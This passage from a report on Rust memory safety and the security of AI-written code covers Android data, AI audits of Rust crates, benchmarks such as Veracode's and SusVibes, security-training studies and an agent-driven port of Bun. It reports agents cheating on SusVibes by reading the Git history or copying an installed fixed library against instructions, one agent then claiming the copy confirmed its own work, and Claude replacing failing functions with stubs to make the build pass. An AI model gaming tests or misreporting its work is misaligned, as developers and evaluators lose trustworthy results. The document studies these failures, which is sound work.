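Google's figures for Android suggest that Rust speeds up development, contrary to the common objection that safer languages slow developers down. Among medium and large changes, developers had to roll back Rust changes (withdraw them because they had caused an unexpected problem) about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions.

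Google compared changes of similar size and included only those by Android's own platform developers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust code is slightly denser, so a Rust change does slightly more than a C++ change of the same size, which if anything favours C++ in the comparison. Google also tracked the figures over three years, and the gap in review time widened between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep tentatively attributes this to the team's growing experience with Rust.

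These controls are sensible, but they don't account for the age of the surrounding code. A change to a tangled old C++ component is more likely to break something than a change to a recent Rust one, regardless of language. So the fourfold difference probably overstates the benefit of switching languages alone. It is still good evidence that Rust didn't make work much harder for Android's developers once they had learned it.

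A migration can also make other defences unnecessary. After Chromium moved its QR code generator to Rust, it removed the generator's sandbox, and generating QR codes became 20 times faster, according to Google.

### The Linux kernel

Few other organisations have published results as detailed as Android's. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* notes that Microsoft attributes 70% of its vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, and Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* gives a figure of up to 70% for Chromium. Both figures describe the problem before a migration, so they don't measure the effect of one.

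The Linux kernel has begun to accept Rust, and it received its first CVE for Rust code in December 2025. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wrote in his announcement that the vulnerability could only crash the system and that the kernel team issued 159 CVEs for C code the same day.

The comparison of 159 to 1 means little because the kernel contains far more C than Rust. When an LWN reader asked why Rust had so few CVEs, gregkh (2025) guessed in *CVEs for experimental (rust) code* that the kernel had not used much Rust before then.

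The flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, the part of the kernel that lets Android programs communicate with each other. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* describes a function that took a lock, moved the items of a shared list to a temporary list, released the lock and then went through the temporary list. Meanwhile, another thread could try to remove one of those items from the original list. The removal was an `unsafe` operation in Rust, and it was safe only if the item was in the original list or in no list. Because the item was in the temporary list, both threads could change its links at once and corrupt them. The fix was to take items directly off the original list.

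The unsafe line and the function that broke its condition were in different places, and each looked reasonable by itself, which is why Kern wants reviewers to read the whole module. The bug also shows that experienced kernel developers can get such a condition wrong. The code will soon matter more, since Kroah-Hartman expects the kernel to drop the C version of Binder, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026).

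Kroah-Hartman still expects large benefits, and not just for memory safety. According to Rudra (2026), in *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!*, he estimates that around 60% of kernel bugs come from unchecked errors and unreleased locks, both of which Rust handles at compile time. A proposed type called `Untrusted<T>` could raise the total to 80%. It would mark data from users or hardware, and the compiler would reject code that uses the data before validating it. `TrustedSqlString` applies the same idea in reverse by labeling trusted text. Kroah-Hartman has reviewed the kernel's security bugs since 2005, but his estimate is a forecast, and as of May 2026 the kernel had not adopted `Untrusted<T>`.

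### What AI audits of Rust found

Google's estimate of one flaw per 5 million lines of Rust depends on how thoroughly people searched for flaws. In 2026, several researchers used AI agents to search other Rust code more thoroughly.

In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) used AI agents to audit 19 widely used crates (Rust libraries and programs). Most were bindings, which wrap a C or C++ library so that Rust programs can call it. A binding is sound if no program written purely in safe Rust can use it to cause undefined behaviour. The agents found 213 bugs that caused undefined behaviour, and safe code alone could trigger 191 of them.

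One bug was in a binding for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. The `auth_methods` function asks a server how a given user may log in:

```
let methods = session.auth_methods("alice")?;   // text in a buffer owned by C code
session.auth_methods("bob")?;                   // the C code frees that buffer
println!("{methods}");                          // reads freed memory
```

This is a use-after-free in a program with no unsafe blocks. The C library keeps the text valid only until the next call, but the binding's types do not express that limit, so the Rust compiler accepts the code.

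The audits that found the 213 bugs cost about $1,350 in total, or roughly $5 per finding, excluding one crate with no cost record. Momeu and Sen had reported 78 findings to maintainers, who had fixed 24 and rejected none. A separate audit of the kernel's Rust code found 11 more cases of undefined behaviour.

But a program can use an unsound library without being vulnerable. Most of the bugs occur only when a program uses the library in an unusual way, and Momeu and Sen showed no way to reach any of the kernel bugs from an ordinary program. They also chose crates that interact directly with C code or the operating system, where safe Rust helps least. The 213 bugs therefore shouldn't be compared with Google's one, which was a potential vulnerability in a finished component. The 213 bugs do suggest that the density for Rust will rise as people run such audits on more code. The density for C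 will rise too, since the same kind of agent also finds memory-safety flaws in C.

Other audits found mostly milder problems. Davidoff (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to find dozens of issues in popular crates, none of them "truly devastating". The worst was a bug in an image decoder that could write outside a block of memory, but only on a 32-bit system with a very large image. Firefox and Chromium are adopting a different decoder for the same format, in which the audit found no problems.

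Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, confirmed 63 findings in Rust projects by reproducing each one in a running program. Two were in Chromium's image code and six in OpenAI's Codex. Many were crashes, extreme slowdowns triggered by certain inputs, or ordinary logic errors. These are security bugs, and some would be serious on a busy server, but most languages would allow them.

### How much carries over to AI authors

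Skilled engineers wrote most of the code behind Android's record with memory-safe languages, and their colleagues reviewed it. How much of the benefit carries over to AI-written code depends on how much of it came from the languages rather than from the engineers and their reviewers.

The compiler's part should carry over in full. If 4% of the code is in unsafe blocks, the rest has no memory-safety flaws, and the unsafe lines are as flawed as C, the density of those flaws falls 25-fold (1 ÷ 0.04). This estimate doesn't depend on anyone taking special care with unsafe code.

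Any reduction beyond 25-fold must come from other sources, such as careful wrapping and review. On Google's own figures, these add another factor of 200. With the pessimistic corrections above, the total reduction is only 45-fold, so they add less than a factor of two. The data cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, so it is unclear how much of the reduction would be lost if an AI author were careless with unsafe code.

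The share of code in unsafe blocks was only 4% because human programmers limited their use of them. If an agent put 20% of its code in unsafe blocks, the compiler's contribution would shrink from 25-fold to fivefold. The amount of unsafe code can vary greatly in automatic translation from C. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) reports that the output often contains unsafe code, while *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes translations that eliminated or mitigated all 18 applicable vulnerabilities. A project can forbid unsafe code in its own files with one line, and most applications could do so. As the SSH example shows, this doesn't protect them from flaws in the libraries they use.

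Review is the step most at risk. Bappy and colleagues found that engineers review AI-written code inconsistently, and the volume of that code is growing. Rust helps by marking the places that most need attention, and agents can do some of the checking. But Momeu and Sen found that agents rarely confirmed their findings with a tool unless told to, and that repeated audits of the same code found different bugs. Several cheap audits would therefore be better than one, with a person still responsible for approving new unsafe code.

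The figures on rollbacks and review time are the least likely to apply to AI-written code, because they measure how people work together, and an agent can revise a change many times before anyone sees it.

The decay model, by contrast, suggests that the language of new code matters more when AI writes it, because there is much more of it. If a codebase grows at a steady rate g and flaws last λ on average, the average line has g/(g + 1/λ) times as many remaining flaws as a new line. Under Google's assumptions, where the code doubles every six years and λ is 2.5 years, this is 22%. If AI made the code double every year, it would be 63%, because far more of the code would be young. Faster detection would offset some of this increase, but even if AI audits cut λ to one year, the figure would be 41%, still almost twice 22%.

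## Whether models and their security training hold up in testing

Flaws in new code matter more the faster a codebase grows, and models write a growing share of that code. Android's record doesn't show how often models introduce flaws, because it mostly covers code written by people. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, and the results differ widely. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote secure code in 68% of the tasks on one benchmark, but wrote code that was both secure and functional in only 24% on another. Much of the gap comes from differences in task selection and grading.

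### Analysers, attacks and tests in real projects

Static analysis is the easiest way to judge generated code, because researchers can grade thousands of answers without running them or writing a test for each task. But an analyser detects only the patterns its makers have described, and it doesn't check whether the code works, so an empty file would pass.

BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues released in early 2025, tests model-written programs by running and attacking them. In each of its 392 tasks, a model writes the server code for one of 28 web applications in one of 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark first checks whether the application works, then tries attacks that security experts designed. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for only about 60% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs. Those scores are out of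 date, but researchers still use the benchmark. A program that withstands the benchmark's attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

Tests inside existing software projects come closest to how people use coding agents. The agent adds a feature to a large program, and hidden tests check whether the feature works and whether the code contains a particular security flaw. These tests can catch mistakes that depend on code elsewhere in the program, which a test of a single function would miss. However, they cover only flaws that somebody thought to test for. If the project is public, the model may also have seen the correct answer during training.

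### Veracode's 80 small tasks

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has tested models regularly since 2025. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four bug classes and four programming languages. Each task is a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. The prompt does not ask for security. Veracode grades the answers with its own static analyser and does not test whether they work, so the pass rate measures only security. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found that answers rarely passed only because they failed to do the task.

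In July 2026, 11 models had an average pass rate of 56%, almost the same as the 55% in Veracode's first report. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, at 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Of the four languages, Python had the highest pass rate, at 63%, and Java had the lowest, at 30%.

The differences between bug classes were even larger. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection in 83%, but cross-site scripting in only 15% and log injection in 12%. (In log injection, an attacker adds line breaks to text that a program records, which can forge log entries.) Veracode's explanation is that a bound parameter is the safe choice in any query, so a model can learn to use one by habit. To tell whether text needs cleaning before it goes into a web page or a log, the model needs to know whether the text came from an outsider.

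Veracode's test cannot establish its claim that this is an architectural limitation that more training data will not solve. The test gives the model one function and leaves out the code that would show where the text came from. A coding agent could look up that code. The result does show where a safe library would help most. Google's template system, for example, cleans text according to where it appears in the page, so neither a person nor a model has to trace where it came from.

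Even 83% is a poor result for SQL injection, because it means models got 17% of the queries wrong, compared with the 1% assumed in the earlier example. If errors were independent, an application with five queries would have a 61% chance of at least one injection flaw (1 − 0.83⁵). The error rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because Veracode designed the tasks to invite mistakes.

Veracode (2026) announced a "meaningful gain" in October. Models scored 62% on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared a record 73%. The announcement gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. Each task is worth 1.25 points, so the best score rose by less than one task in a year. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the average may have risen partly because Veracode tested a different set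 of models.

Vonk also found that the reported averages are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores average 62%, but the results for the four bug classes average 50% and those for the four languages average 53%. The July report has a similar mismatch. Every bug class and every language has 20 tasks, so the averages should roughly agree if they cover the same models. The most likely explanation is that the breakdowns include every model tested since the series began, more than 100 by July.

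If so, the figures for Python and Java cover several generations of models, and the breakdowns hide recent progress. The pass rate for cross-site scripting rose from 15% in July to 18% in October. For 18 new models to raise the average of about 100 older ones that much, they would have to score about 33%. By the same calculation, the new models would score only about 13% for log injection, so that weakness would remain.

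### SusVibes: features that people got wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, which tests coding agents on real open-source projects in Python. The first version had 200 tasks covering 77 CWE categories. The version presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 has 186 tasks and 79 categories, compared with 13 for BaxBench. Each task starts from a vulnerability that programmers introduced and later fixed:

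1. The researchers find a recorded change that fixed the vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They return the project to its state just before the fix.
3. One AI agent deletes the vulnerable feature, and another writes a request for it that does not mention the danger.
4. The agent under test reads the request and the project, then writes the feature again.

To make sure the tests measure the right thing, Zhao and colleagues run them on three versions of the project and keep the task only if the results are as follows:

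| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original feature, with the vulnerability | Pass | Fail |
| Feature after the fix | Pass | Pass |

The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175. SWE-Agent, an open-source agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code most often, for 57.0% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

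One task, taken from the web framework Django, required the agent to write the function that checks a password. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password, because it runs a fake check when there is nothing to compare. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password. Its answer was correct, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames exist.

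SusVibes is better suited to comparing agents with one another, or with their own earlier versions, than to estimating how often AI-written code is vulnerable in general. Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human programmer had already got wrong, so the original programmers would score zero by the same measure. The benchmark is also of little use for assessing memory safety, the main benefit of Android's migration, because Python programs seldom manage memory directly.

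The security tests can pass insecure code and reject secure code. Each task has only 3.5 of these tests on average, so a solution that passes them may still have a flaw they don't check for. Some of the original tests rejected secure solutions because they required details of one particular fix. Zhao and colleagues checked all the security tests by hand and rewrote the ones that did this.

Two other tests gave the agent more help than the standard prompt, which already included a general reminder about security. The first named the exact CWE category. This raised the secure-and-functional rate from 11.8% to 15.1% (from about 22 tasks to 28), though slightly fewer solutions worked. In the second, the agent chose the likely categories itself from the full list. The secure-and-functional rate was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

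This weakens the argument that models can already write secure code and only need to do so unprompted. The proportional gain was similar to Claude Opus 4.5's in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, but most solutions still failed. Information about the type of flaw is apparently not enough when the agent also has to work out how it could arise in a large, unfamiliar program. However, Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and newer models do considerably better.

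### Agents that found the published fix

Endor Labs uses SusVibes for the Agent Security League, a public leaderboard of commercial agents. The company has an interest in the results, since its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* also advertises its security product for coding agents. But academics designed SusVibes, and when Endor Labs repeated four of their original runs, its secure-and-functional rates were within three percentage points of theirs.

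Each task came with a history of the project's changes, recorded in a tool called Git. This history still included the original fix, and some agents used it. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used the history in 163 of 200 tasks, although the prompt had told it not to. Endor Labs strengthened the prompt and began discarding solutions that came from the history.

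That did not prevent all cheating. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an agent that found a fixed copy of the library it was working on among the project's installed files. The agent copied the code character for character, then wrote that the copy confirmed what it had already worked out. More often, the model reproduced the fix from its training data. Some solutions repeated long comments from the published fix or included its vulnerability number, which the task had never mentioned. This kind of recall accounted for 137 of the 182 cases that Endor Labs confirmed as cheating.

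Endor Labs does not count a solution as a pass if the model recalled it from a published fix. A programmer who remembers such a fix is right to use it, but new code has no published fix to remember. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that excluding recalled fixes lowers the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 falls only from 41.3% to 37.4%.

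Counting recalled fixes as failures is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without recalling the fix. Endor Labs scores about 179 of the 200 original tasks, after excluding some with overly strict tests. If it also excluded the tasks where it rejected a working solution because of recall, both models would score about 40%. Fable 5.1's lead therefore depends on how Endor Labs treats recall. If some recall went undetected, the true scores would be lower.

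Recall could also distort tests of security training, because SVEN, SafeCoder and AuraForge all use public vulnerability fixes. A model trained on the fixes behind SusVibes could score higher on that benchmark without getting better at writing new code.

### Scores up to September 2026

Even after these corrections, security has improved:

| Agent and model | Published | Functional | Secure and functional | Secure share of working code |
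|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

When the leaderboard opened in April, Compagna concluded that agents were getting better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. Later scores do not support this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 wrote working code at nearly the same rate, but Fable 5.1's working code was more than three times as likely to be secure.

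Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* reports that the secure-and-functional rate had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across ten runs of the same 20 tasks. It recommends an uncertainty of two to three points for the published scores. Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) scores Fable 5.1 at 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one task.

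Scores also depend on the agent software. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor but 19% in Claude Code. That gap is as large as many of the differences between models, so a model's score can rise without any change to its weights.

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a similar gap between working code and secure code in an evaluation of four models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83–95% of the tasks, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw under test. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

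Most of these flaws do not show up in normal use. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes a task from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The code must copy an array's data before it stores its new length. If the agent reverses the two steps, every functional test still passes, but a program can write outside the array.

Fable 5.1 wrote 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, and a developer would have to check all 156 to find the secure ones. Haynes estimates that checking them would cost $7,800, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for the model. The estimate assumes that a person reads every line. Automatic tools could reduce the work, though an analyser would probably miss a mistake as subtle as the one in the Vyper task.

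The best recent solutions do support the case for training in one respect. A task from Home Assistant, a home-automation program, asked for a feature that shows the error log over the network. The original version had served the log as an ordinary file, which anyone on the network could read without logging in. Before writing any code, Fable 5.1 read how the program served files and noticed that serving the log this way bypassed the login check. It then built a version that required a login, which no other agent on the leaderboard had done. The model identified the missing access check from the surrounding code, without a rule requiring it to look for one.

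The scores may have improved because the companies trained their models for security, or because the models became better at understanding large programs. Endor Labs and Veracode test finished models, so they cannot separate these causes. Doing so requires comparing the same model with and without security training, and most public comparisons of this kind use small models.

### The audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec

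In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested three methods with large reported security gains. SVEN (2023) uses prefix tuning, and SafeCoder (2024) uses instruction tuning. PromSec leaves the model unchanged. It checks the model's generated code for flaws, repairs the code and uses the repaired version to improve the prompt, repeating this until it finds no more flaws or reaches a limit.

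The audit first repeated each method's own security test with altered prompts. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions as a beginner's informal question. In another, it reversed any security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". Other versions removed most of the comments or added code that never runs.

SVEN's safety rate on a 2-billion-parameter model was 93.7% with the original prompts. It fell by about 9 points with the beginner's questions and 13 points with the reversed advice. SafeCoder's rate started at 89.0% and fell by 2.7 and 8.4 points respectively. The beginner's questions are the better test of everyday use, because reversed advice amounts to asking for insecure code and a model that follows instructions may produce it. PromSec's rate rose with every change, from 88% to as much as 98%, which made Tessa and colleagues suspect that it was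 learning to pass the analyser's checks.

They therefore ran all three methods on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose tests check both function and security. The table shows each result as a share of all attempts, including those that produced no code:

| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyser CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Code does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
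| Code passes the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Code passes, beginner's question | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Code passes, reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The audit's main finding is that static analysis overstates security by 7 to 21 times, which is the first row divided by the third. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated one PromSec example secure, even though it crashed as soon as it ran. The code was supposed to read data from a web request but treated the request as a different type of object.

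The analysers are not meant to check whether code works, so "overstates security" is a little unfair. Some of the failures were also due to the form of the code. PromSec, for example, wrote a script that correctly generated a 2,048-bit encryption key, but it failed the tests because the task had asked for a function with a particular name. The figure of 37–60% for outputs that did not work also needs care, because the summary describes it as a share of the "secure" outputs, while the tables give it as a share of all attempts.

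A more serious problem affects the audit's best-known result, that only 3–17% of outputs were secure and functional after the prompts changed. Tessa and colleagues counted an output only if it passed both analysers, GPT-4o's review and the tests, so the share passing all four checks can't exceed the share passing the tests. Yet the combined figures they report for the original prompts, 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, are all higher than the test results in the table. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined figures almost exactly match the results of GPT-4o's review, so they may not include the tests.

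The test results alone are even lower, at 1.3–4.8% with the changed prompts. They were only 3.0–13.3% with the original prompts, so much of the fall from the methods' advertised scores of around 90% came from a stricter test on different tasks. Missing answers caused some of the further decline. When the prompt was a beginner's question, SafeCoder produced code in only 45.7% of attempts, down from 73.4%.

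The audit also omits the most useful comparison, which is how the same models perform on CodeSecEval without the security methods. It therefore cannot show whether the methods broke code that would otherwise have worked. The underlying models were weak, so much of their code might have failed anyway.

Dai, Xu and Tao made that comparison in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), later published at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. They applied four methods and tested the same generated code for both security and function, using three static analysers and two language models to look for flaws. The methods often made the code more secure but less functional. Some deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task, and many cut the original model's combined performance on security and function by more than half. CodeQL also missed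 several vulnerabilities. The study provides stronger evidence than the audit does that early security methods could do real harm.

### What newer training methods have fixed

Advocates of training can reply that this evidence comes from old methods and weak models. SafeCoder's model, CodeLlama-7B, dates from 2023, and PromSec used GPT-3.5. Later researchers began to reward working code as well as secure code. SecCoderX, SRCode and SecPI mostly raised the share of code that was both secure and working.

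These results show that security training doesn't have to break code, but not that it works equally well on harder tasks. SecPI's gain was much smaller on BaxBench, which requires whole applications, than on CWEval's small, self-contained problems. SusVibes would be harder still, because the agent also has to understand an existing project.

Sensitivity to wording also remains a concern. A model trained to write secure code should still do so when a beginner words the prompt, since beginners are among those most likely to accept the code without checking it. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording than CodeGen or CodeLlama, but a high score on a benchmark's standard prompts cannot show that they are.

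### Whether trained behaviour carries over

Research on other kinds of training gives some idea of how well security training might carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act, and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but not on separate audits.

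If security training works the same way, thousands of examples resembling a benchmark's tasks may mainly raise the benchmark score, while teaching the model to reason about what an attacker could do should carry over better to other tasks. That fits SecPI's finding that training on injection flaws also helped with memory safety. The comparison is loose, though, because a model that avoids harmful actions in a story may still overlook a timing difference in a password check.

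Anthropic's later assessment is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same may be true of secure coding. A model that reliably uses bound parameters in a short Python function might not do so midway through a long task in another language.

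Reinforcement learning adds a further risk, which Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

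The grader in security training might be a static analyser, a second model or a set of attacks, and each misses some vulnerabilities. A model that learns to satisfy its grader will write secure code only where the grader can distinguish it from insecure code. Authorisation is an obvious weak point, because a model trained against a static analyser could leave out the check every time without losing reward.

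## Whether models work within a constraint or around it

A model can learn to satisfy its grader without writing secure code, and a compiler is also a kind of grader. The compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, but an agent told to clear the errors can often do so without fixing the underlying problem. Most practical languages have escape hatches that let a programmer switch off a rule or satisfy it in form only.

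### Ways to silence a compiler

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, give an example from the translation of C into Rust. In simplified form, a loop reads lines of text and collects them in a list:

```
let mut names: Vec<&str> = vec![];
while names.len() < count {
    let line = next_line();      // a new String each time
    names.push(line.trim());     // the list borrows from line
}                                // Rust frees line here
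```

As in the earlier `alice` example, the references would outlast the text, so the compiler rejects the program. The proper fix is to change the list's type to `Vec<String>` so that the list owns its text. According to Liu and colleagues, models whose first small edits fail tend to use `unsafe` or `Box::leak`, which stops Rust from ever freeing a piece of memory. Calling `Box::leak` removes the error, but the program then leaks a little memory with every line it reads.

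The main hatches in Rust are:

- **Unsafe blocks.** As the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* explains, code marked `unsafe` can follow raw pointers, change global variables and call functions that are themselves marked unsafe.
- **Type casts.** A cast can turn a reference into a raw pointer, whose lifetime the compiler does not track. It can also silently squeeze a number into a smaller type, with the same result as the overflow in the image parser.
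- **Leaks.** `Box::leak` ends an argument about lifetimes by making the memory permanent.
- **Stubs.** A stub is a function with the right inputs and outputs but no working body.
- **Disabled checks.** A short annotation can tell the compiler or an analyser to ignore a rule.

Of these, only unsafe code can break memory safety by itself, but the others can still do harm. If an agent replaces an authorisation check with a stub that approves every request, the program still compiles, but anyone can read the records the check protected.

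### Sixteen thousand errors as a work list

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what happened when agents had to make a very large program pass the Rust compiler's checks. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Sumner did much of the port with a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The account is therefore a company describing its own model's work, though outsiders can read the resulting code.

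Bun had frequent memory bugs, even though its developers fuzzed it around the clock and ran a memory-error detector on every change. Its rewrite plan, quoted in the forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, included a count of 108 bugs, about 88 of them in Zig code. According to the plan, 75 would not compile in a language with ownership rules like Rust's.

The port took 11 days in May 2026 and covered 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner began with a three-hour conversation in which Claude wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Claude then examined every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to stay valid, which Rust, unlike Zig, requires programmers to state. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections, but none of the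 translated code worked yet.

Sumner then used the compiler's errors as a work list. After Claude had divided the program into roughly 100 crates, there were about 16,000 errors. For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler once, saved the errors by file and gave them to agents to fix, again with two reviewers. Every error included its location and the rule the code had broken, so dozens of agents could work at once without a person telling them where to look.

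Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so the port also depended on Bun's tests. These were written in TypeScript, so they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests making nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, when every test passed on every platform, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

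michaellady (2026), in *Lessons learned*, an AI-assisted analysis of the port, notes that the team did adjust some tests in the last 48 hours. At least one change had an innocent explanation. Rust used less working memory than Zig, so a test that expected deeply nested input to cause an error no longer got one.

By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed, and 19 known regressions in the Rust version, all since repaired. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which a compiler can't detect.

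### Stubs that compiled

Claude did look for a way around the compiler. When Sumner asked it to get all the crates to compile, it replaced the functions that had errors with stubs. In Rust this takes one line:

```
fn find_user(name: &str) -> Option<User> {
    todo!()      // compiles, but stops the program when called
}
```

The compiler accepts `todo!()` whatever the function's return type, because the function never returns. Claude also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that the reviewing agents should reject code if a workaround needed a paragraph of justification. Both habits stopped within a few hours.

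One extra instruction was enough, so Claude had most likely taken an ambiguous request literally. But Sumner knew the code well and read the agents' output for most of the 11 days. Bun's tests would also have caught most of the stubs, since a function that stops the program fails its tests. Someone who asks an agent to "fix the build" on a small website may have neither that oversight nor those tests. Tests might also miss the stubbed authorisation check, because it passes every test in which an authorised person asks for the record.

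The reviewers and the tests both missed one placeholder. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the port set the block size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment calling this a stand-in for a later phase. This cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit and then hit an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust's bounds check limited the damage to a crash by stopping the program before it could write past the end of the list. The Zig version had no such check on macOS or Linux.

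Sumner used instructions for some problems and enforced limits for others. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that shelved or discarded uncommitted changes, and Sumner solved this by telling them not to use those commands. But some tests opened as many network connections as the machine allowed or started thousands of processes. Sumner wrote that these "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", and had Linux enforce limits on memory and processor time.

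Another instruction seems to have lapsed because no program checked it. The porting guide required a status note at the end of every Rust file, but michaellady found one in only 1 of the 1,448 merged files. This is weak evidence, since the agents may have removed the notes while tidying up.

### Freeing a pipe twice

A more serious bug involved no attempt to avoid the compiler. Bun talks to other programs through pipes, which a C library called libuv manages. The translated code for closing a pipe looked roughly like this:

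```
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)   // ask libuv to close it
}                                           // Rust frees pipe here
```

It compiled without errors and went wrong as follows:

1. The variable `pipe` owns the block of memory that describes the pipe.
2. The call to `close` only asks libuv to close the pipe. libuv keeps the block's address and does the work a moment later.
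3. The variable goes out of scope, so Rust frees the block.
4. libuv uses the freed block, which is a use-after-free.
5. libuv then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the block a second time. A double free can corrupt the allocator's records, and attackers can sometimes exploit that.

Zig does not free memory automatically, so step 3 would not have happened in the original. Rust's ownership rule normally prevents this kind of bug, but here it helped cause it, because the compiler did not track the address that C code still held. The SSH library that Momeu and Sen audited had the same weakness. A wrapper whose `close` took ownership of the pipe instead of borrowing it would have prevented the mistake, because Rust would have had nothing left to free in step 3.

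A second copy of Claude found the bug before the merge. It saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. The fix was `Box::leak(pipe).close(...)`, which stops Rust from freeing the block so that `on_pipe_close` can free it. `Box::leak`, which had been a way around the constraint in the line-reading loop, was the correct choice here.

Michaellady describes another way a faithful translation can add bugs. Rust's compiler assumes that while one part of a program holds a mutable reference to a value, nothing else changes that value, and it optimises accordingly. Bun often calls JavaScript code, which can call back into Bun and change the same object. The team's own audit confirmed 23 places where this had produced faulty machine code, such as code that reused an old value instead of reading the current one. According to michaellady, the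 team fixed 22 before the merge and missed one. Code that gets around Rust's rules can therefore be less safe than the same code in a language without them.

### What 13,000 unsafe blocks mean

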